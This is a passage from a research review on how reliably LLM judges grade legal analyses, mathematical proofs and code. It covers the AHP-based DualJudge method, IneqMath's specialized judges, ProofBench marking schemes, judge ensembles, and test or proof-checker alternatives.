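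With so few model-written solutions, winning rates would probably have fallen even if the judges were just as good at marking them. However, other measures also suggest that GPT-5.4-mini did worse on these solutions. Its correlation with the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and its kappa on pass-or-fail decisions from 0.60 to 0.40. With only 15 model-written solutions, these drops suggest a weakness but don't establish one. This matters because benchmarks mostly use judges to mark model-written answers.

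Fan and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with judges matching the experts' marks less well on answers written by people than on answers written by models. The instructions may explain the difference. Fan and colleagues designed theirs for model-written answers, while the German prompt tells the judge that it is grading students.

Errors on single solutions matter less when the aim is to rank models. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 16 points shrinks to about 0.7 in an average over 581 cases, the size of the study's largest set. The other five judges ranked the 12 models much as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. However, averaging doesn't remove a bias towards particular models. Nagl and colleagues also warn against using the judge to grade students.

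### Appeal judgments and questions about statutes

Agreement is more uneven on a longer writing task. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,351 Chinese cases that went to appeal. Models receive the first court's judgment and any new evidence, then write the appeal court's judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores the draft from 0 to 5 on its ruling, facts, use of law and reasoning.

Four legal experts reviewed 50 of the drafts. The rank correlation between their scores and the LLM judge's was 0.770 for the ruling, 0.710 for reasoning, 0.630 for the use of law and only 0.453 for the facts. The correlation for the ruling may be high partly because a draft gets 0 if it upholds a judgment that the real court reversed, or reverses one that the court upheld. If the experts also followed this rule, many of their scores would match the LLM judge's automatically.

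Yang and colleagues call the evaluation reliable, which is too strong for the factual scores. They don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so the correlation of 0.453 could mean that the judge missed factual errors or that experts differ over which omissions matter.

Questions about what a statute requires are easier to label, because they often have a definite answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions about Korean fire-safety rules, with official answers from the National Fire Agency. One question is whether an open corridor counts towards a floor's area when officials decide if the floor is legally "windowless", which brings extra requirements such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree refers to a decree under the Building Act, which measures floor area from the centerlines of the walls.

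When a question has a definite answer, researchers can count false acceptances and false rejections, which they can't do when answers are marked out of 18. But a judge that sees only the fire-safety decree can't check an answer about the corridor, because the definition is in the other decree. A judge that relies on memory may also apply old law and reject an answer because it follows the current law. Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues note that models trained on older text often cite the obsolete standards.

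### Order, length and self-preference

The Swiss, German and Chinese judges score one answer at a time, so these studies don't show how order would affect a pairwise judge of legal answers. JudgeBench uses pairs, but each of its sets has only 11 legal pairs, so one pair changes the result by nine percentage points. The evidence for showing legal answers in both orders therefore comes from other fields.

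The evidence on length is indirect. In the German study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions to the 15 cases, averaging 2,355 words, but came fifth of 12. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 1,422 words. Length alone didn't decide the ranking, but Sonnet might have scored even lower with shorter solutions.

Instructions can also affect how a judge treats length. The Swiss judges had to penalize most material that wasn't in the professor's answer unless they were certain it was correct and relevant, while the experts didn't deduct marks for legally sound additions. A long answer with a correct extra argument could therefore lose marks with the judge but not with the experts. Yang and colleagues had experts check their judge partly because they were concerned about verbosity bias, but comparing the judge's scores with the experts' can't reveal that bias if the experts also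 prefer longer drafts.

The German results show hints of self-preference. GPT-5.4-mini scored its own solutions 2.5 points higher on average than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, whereas the other five judges all scored DeepSeek's higher, by 5 to 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini may favor its own writing, or it may overlook the same legal issues when judging as it did when writing. With 15 solutions per model, chance could also play a part.

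Gemini 3.1 Pro's leniency may point to a broader preference for model-written text. Its marks were 18.2 points above the reviewers' for model-written solutions, compared with 6.8 for human-written ones. Testing whether style is responsible would require rewriting the solutions, as in mathematics and code, and having lawyers confirm that the legal argument hadn't changed.

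## Do separate criteria, reference solutions or several judges fix the errors?

Each remedy fixes some errors, but none can correct a judge that fails to notice the fault in an answer. Scoring separate criteria helps weaker judges, perhaps largely by breaking ties, but adds little for strong ones. A marking scheme written for the specific problem helps more than a reference solution. Requiring several judges to agree to accept an answer reduces false acceptances but rejects more correct answers. Asking for a single overall verdict therefore causes only some of the errors.

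### Weighing criteria two at a time

He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* that a single verdict combines several questions into one step and may miss what matters in mathematics, coding and legal analysis. Their alternative is based on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed for decisions that involve several criteria.

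The judge doesn't set the weights directly. It compares the criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose it decides that correctness counts 5 times as much as efficiency and 7 times as much as readability, and that efficiency counts twice as much as readability:

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1 | 2 |
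| Readability | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights *w* are the solution of *Aw = λw*, where *A* is this table and *λ* its largest eigenvalue. With three criteria, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide each root by the sum of all three. The roots are 3.27, 0.74 and 0.41, so the weights are about 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09.

The three comparisons don't quite fit together. If correctness counts 5 times as much as efficiency, and efficiency twice as much as readability, correctness should count 10 times as much as readability, not 7. The consistency ratio measures this mismatch:

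*consistency ratio = (λ − K) ÷ (K − 1) ÷ R*

K is the number of criteria. R is the average value of (λ − K) ÷ (K − 1) for tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. Here λ is 3.014, so the ratio is about 0.012. He and colleagues accept ratios up to 0.15. Above that, their program adjusts the comparisons, and if that fails, the judge redoes them.

A fuzzy version replaces each comparison with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, such as 4, 5 and 6. The judge also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, and higher confidence pulls the outer values towards the middle one. At 0.8, the range 4 to 6 shrinks to 4.8 to 5.2. Using ranges probably changes few clear verdicts. Even at zero confidence, when every comparison can vary by one step either way, the weight of readability in the example rises only from 0.094 to 0.099. The ranges also express uncertainty about how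 much each criterion matters, not about whether the program works.

DualJudge, the method that He and colleagues recommend, mixes the criteria-based score with an ordinary direct score:

*final score = α × criteria-based score + (1 − α) × direct score*

*α = e^(−7 × consistency ratio)*

With a ratio of 0.012, α is about 0.92, so the direct score has little weight. If it favored the other answer by 3 points out of 10, it would overturn the criteria-based verdict only if that verdict's margin were below about 0.27 points. At the limit of 0.15, α falls to 0.35 and the direct score carries most of the weight.

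Consistent weights don't make the scores right. Take the two *second_largest* programs from the sample prompts, of which only B works, with invented scores and the weights above:

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Readability | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, if the judge sees the bug | 2 | 9 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Solution A, if the judge misses it | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Solution B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.6 |

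A judge that misses the bug rates the broken program higher. The consistency ratio is 0.012 whether or not the judge catches the bug, so DualJudge gives the wrong verdict the same weight as the right one.

### Better judgment or fewer ties?

He and colleagues tested four judges on the 620 pairs of JudgeBench, which include those written by GPT-4o and those written by Claude. These are the accuracies in percent with scores from 1 to 10:

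| Judge | Direct score | Criteria | Fuzzy criteria | Best DualJudge version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

The weakest judge improved most, from 69.83% to 77.60%. The strongest did slightly better with the direct score (87.38%) than with DualJudge (87.19%), and it did worse with criteria alone. He and colleagues suggest that a capable model already weighs the criteria internally.

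Ties are another possible explanation. The direct method gives each answer a whole-number score, so two answers can easily tie, while a weighted sum of several scores rarely does. In an example from He and colleagues, two answers tie on the direct score and the criteria break the tie. The researchers don't state how they counted ties, but they probably didn't give half credit, because nearly all their subject scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

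If ties counted as wrong, breaking them by any method would raise accuracy. DualJudge's gain for GPT-OSS-20B is 48 pairs. If the direct scores tied on 96 of the 620 pairs, or 15%, tossing a coin for each tie would also gain 48 on average. That tie rate is plausible, since judges on CodeJudgeBench tied on at least 37% of pairs when they scored programs separately from 1 to 5. However, GPT-OSS-20B's direct scores were more accurate on a 1–5 scale (71.8%) than on a 1–10 scale, which is evidence against ties explaining the gain because the shorter scale should produce more of them. The other three judges did slightly worse on the shorter scale.

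A fairer test would let the direct judge break ties too, for example by averaging several runs or asking it to compare the tied answers. It would also give both methods the same amount of computation, because the criteria-based method needs more output from the judge.

The results by subject only partly support the claim about logic-heavy work. On the separate mathematics, reasoning and coding sets, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 240 to 268 correct verdicts out of 312, a gain of 9.0 percentage points. On the remaining 308 pairs, which mostly test knowledge, it rose from 193 to 213, a gain of 6.5 points. Its direct scores were already more accurate on the logic-heavy sets (77% against 63%).

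The strongest evidence for separate criteria comes from coding. With DualJudge, Qwen3.5-9B went from 51 to 65 correct verdicts on the 73 coding pairs, but its total over all 620 pairs rose by only 8, so it must have lost about 6 pairs on other subjects. Each of the two sets has only 11 law pairs, too few to support a conclusion. He et al. list legal analysis among the logic-intensive fields in their introduction, but in their discussion they group law with the factual subjects that gained less.

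### One judge or five on inequality proofs

A more specific kind of decomposition gives each type of error its own judge. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this for IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities. They reworded each problem to have a checkable answer, such as the largest constant C for which an inequality always holds. One judge checks that answer. Four others look for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, logical gaps, rounded numbers used in place of exact ones, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution passes only if all five judges pass it.

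Sheng and colleagues first tried a single holistic judge, told to consider the final answer and all four kinds of flaw. On 80 solutions labelled by people, it agreed poorly with the labels, while the five specialized judges averaged an F1 score of 0.93. The counts below follow from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. "Flawed" means that the solution has the flaw the judge looks for.

| Judge | Model | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected | F1 |
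|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | GPT-4o mini | none | none | 1.00 |
| Special cases | o4-mini | 6 of 42 | 1 of 38 | 0.91 |
| Logical gaps | o4-mini | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0.96 |
| Rounded numbers | o1 | 2 of 39 | 1 of 41 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4.1 mini | 22 of 32 | 1 of 47 | 0.80 |

The average of 0.93 hides a weak arithmetic judge, which accepted more than two thirds of the solutions with arithmetic mistakes. Its F1 was still 0.80 because F1 does not count correct rejections. The average also measures the five verdicts separately, not the combined verdict. If the judges' false rejections are independent, about 10% of entirely sound solutions will fail at least one check.

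The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the task. Sheng and colleagues tried up to eight models for each specialized judge and chose among them using these same 80 solutions, which favors the specialized judges. With the prompt for logical gaps, GPT-4o mini was 64.6% accurate, GPT-4o 71.3% and o4-mini 96.3%, so asking a narrow question wasn't enough to make a weak model a good judge.

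Judges assigned to separate error categories also miss some errors. One solution found the correct minimum for the case where all three variables are equal, then gave it as the minimum for all values. The special-case judge passed the solution because it used calculus rather than just trying a few numbers. Another solution assumed "without loss of generality" that two variables equal 1. The logical-gap judge checked the steps that followed but accepted the assumption.

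### Criteria can hide what is missing

Checking an answer piece by piece works badly when the error is an omission. A proof that leaves out a case may consist entirely of true statements, so a judge that checks each statement separately finds nothing wrong.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found this pattern outside mathematics. Four judges decided whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all, either by applying a detailed rubric to the whole answer or by first splitting it into claims. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. The gap came from partly supported answers, where it reached 33 points for Gemini Flash Lite. On another dataset, splitting the answer was at least as accurate for every judge, mainly because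 it caught more unsupported answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, reaches the same conclusion about completeness.

It may not matter much whether a judge gets the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the two methods and found a clear difference in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and dataset.

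### Nine remedies compared

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias and reported the main results for four of them, alongside a plain prompt. Order swapping alone helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. The table covers the other three. Under "Criteria", the judge gives scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Under "Reasoning", it writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. "Combined" uses both methods and runs each pair in both orders. The figures are percentages of verdicts that match the human label.

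| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Criteria | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Criteria | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
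| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Criteria alone produced no significant gain on MT-Bench for any judge. This is a weak test of decomposed judging, though, because no rule combined the criterion scores into a verdict, and each judge could give any verdict regardless of its scores.

The combined method helped Claude, Llama and Gemini Flash on MT-Bench but didn't help Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. The gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after correction for testing many combinations, but Llama's doesn't. The paper reports three significant gains after correction in some places and two in others; the third is Claude's gain from reasoning. Part of the improvement for Flash and Llama probably comes from marking more ties, because people had marked 24% of these pairs as ties and both judges had marked only 4%. On LLMBar, the same method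 cut Llama's accuracy by 13 points.

Soumik also measured a bias that criteria did not fix. Judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the prose version. It was 0.76 for Gemini Pro and 0.68 for Claude, but 0.10 for GPT-4o. On mathematics questions, Gemini Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time. Two people judging 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's bias to 0.49, but the combined method raised it to 0.73. Someone comparing models on technical questions would do better to format all the answers the same way before a judge sees them.

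These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Soumik doesn't report how each remedy worked on mathematics or coding separately.

### A marking scheme helps more than a solution

Generic criteria such as clarity and completeness apply to any answer, while a marking scheme lists what a solution to one problem must contain. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested how much each improves a judge in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They created ProofBench, a set of 435 olympiad and university-contest proofs that several later studies reuse. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7.

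Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them sound. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. It caps the mark at 5 if the proof of the last step is flawed and gives nothing for merely stating a theorem.

Six judges marked the proofs with and without these aids. The table shows the average difference between their marks and the experts', in points out of 7.

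| Judge | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution helped every judge, though it helped DeepSeek-R1 only slightly. A marking scheme helped all of them much more. Adding the solution to the scheme improved only o3 and made the other five slightly or clearly worse.

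Without aids, all six judges were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. They were too generous to weak proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points more without the aids than with them, while on proofs that deserved 5 to 7 it gave 0.8 points fewer. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without a marking scheme can't tell how far a proof has got. Plausible algebra may look like half a solution even when it contains none of the key steps.

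Some of the improvement comes from giving the judges the same marking schemes that the experts used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its marks moved further from the experts'. A scheme can also mislead a judge. The best version of the judge sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the scheme's structure even though their central claims were false.

The schemes did not remove signs of self-preference either. With both aids, Gemini overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, but undermarked o3's by 0.09. DeepSeek-R1 also overmarked Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 points, about as much as it overmarked its own, so Gemini's proofs may be unusually persuasive.

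Splitting the marking into stages had mixed effects. When judges first decided whether the proof was correct, then listed its errors, and only then gave a mark, o4-mini's average error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Taking the median of five single-stage o3 runs reduced the average error slightly, to 0.93 points from 0.98 for a typical single run. Ma and colleagues named this five-run judge ProofGrader.

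ProofGrader was then used to pick the best of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points. Proofs picked using a correct-or-incorrect verdict averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader also did better than knockout and all-against-all tournaments, whereas on the Open Proof Corpus, comparing proofs in pairs worked better than scoring them separately. The marking scheme probably explains much of this difference, since o3 chose much worse when it scored proofs without one.

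### Three cheap judges that must agree

Grayzel tested whether a reference solution makes an expensive judge unnecessary. On 200 olympiad proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' pass-or-fail decisions 87.5% of the time (85.1% averaged over four runs), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them 86.0% of the time (88.1% over four runs). The two expensive judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched them about 85% of the time. Allowing a margin of five percentage points, the two cheaper judges were statistically no worse than either expensive one. Marking all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

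Small models had trailed the leading ones when they judged proofs without a reference solution, and Grayzel thinks the solution provides reasoning that a small model can't produce itself. That fits the results from Ma and colleagues, but Grayzel didn't run the same judges without the solutions. The 12-call prompt ensemble also closed the gap, without using a reference.

The cheap judges had a third member, the lenient Gemma-4-31B, and Grayzel combined their verdicts on 1,000 proofs.

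| Rule | Agreement with experts | Precision (accepted proofs that experts passed) | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 81.5% | 10% | 19% |
| At least two of three accept | 86.3% | 74.4% | 16% | 9% |
| All three accept | 87.9% | 85.5% | 7% | 22% |

A majority vote was no better than the best single judge. Requiring unanimity raised precision to 85.5%, but it rejected more than a fifth of the good proofs, and about one in seven of the proofs it accepted should still have failed. On ProofBench, unanimity raised precision to 88.7% but rejected 41% of the good proofs. The better rule depends on which mistake is worse. Accepting a wrong proof into a training set may do lasting harm, while rejecting a good one may only mean that someone has to generate another.

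Three judges give less protection than their separate error rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same things. Their false acceptance rates are 10%, 18% and 28%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same failing proof about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 3 times in 659. They did so 45 times. Of those cases, 32 may be disputes over partial credit, but the other 13 are still about four times as many as independent mistakes would produce.

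Running one model several times can provide much of the benefit. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on the 200 proofs and accepted a proof only if all three runs did. Agreement with the experts rose from an average of 85.1% for single runs to 88.8%, while a majority vote over the same runs gave 84.7%. Requiring unanimity helps a lenient judge because it rejects flawed proofs that pass only some of the runs. It helps a strict judge less and makes it reject even more good work. Taking the lowest of three scores, as the Swiss law exam benchmark does, works similarly.

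### When a test or a proof checker can replace the judge

For code, running tests can replace the judge when the task depends on a program's output and the tests cover the cases that matter. For *second_largest*, a few well-chosen lists are enough to check whether a solution works, and the result can't be changed by a confident comment or the order in which two programs are presented.

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to read, insecure or needlessly slow. An LLM judge can help identify these problems after the tests have removed the programs that don't work.

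In mathematics, checking only the final answer can miss many flawed solutions. On the 200 IneqMath test problems, o1 answered 62.5% correctly, but only 8.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%. The specialized judges rejected few sound solutions in the labelled set, so such errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Running code helps a judge catch a calculation error only if the code checks the calculation that is wrong. IneqMath's arithmetic judge has a model pick out the calculations in a solution and write Python to check them. One solution added 0.4, 0.0294 and 1.6 and got 3.1294, when the sum is 2.0294. The judge picked out only a single earlier calculation, found it correct and passed the solution.

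A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules, so persuasive wording can't get an invalid step through. But someone has to write the proof in Lean's formal language. In 2025, Ma and colleagues considered automatic translation from ordinary mathematical writing too brittle to rely on, though newer models may have improved it. Grayzel expects people and LLM judges to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover more of research mathematics.

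A checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, the earlier claim that *a* divides *b* whenever *a*² divides *b*² becomes trivial if the translation lets *a* and *b* be any positive real numbers, because every positive real number divides every other. Lean would accept a short proof of that statement, but the proof wouldn't establish the claim for whole numbers. A person or an LLM judge still has to compare the two statements.

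Proof checkers don't give partial credit. A proof with one missing step fails just as a blank page does, so a checker can't replace a marking scheme for grading students or ranking unfinished attempts. It also doesn't assess whether a reader could follow the argument.

Legal analysis has no equivalent of either tool. Software can confirm that a cited article exists and quote its current text, but the task is usually to argue whether the article applies to the facts.
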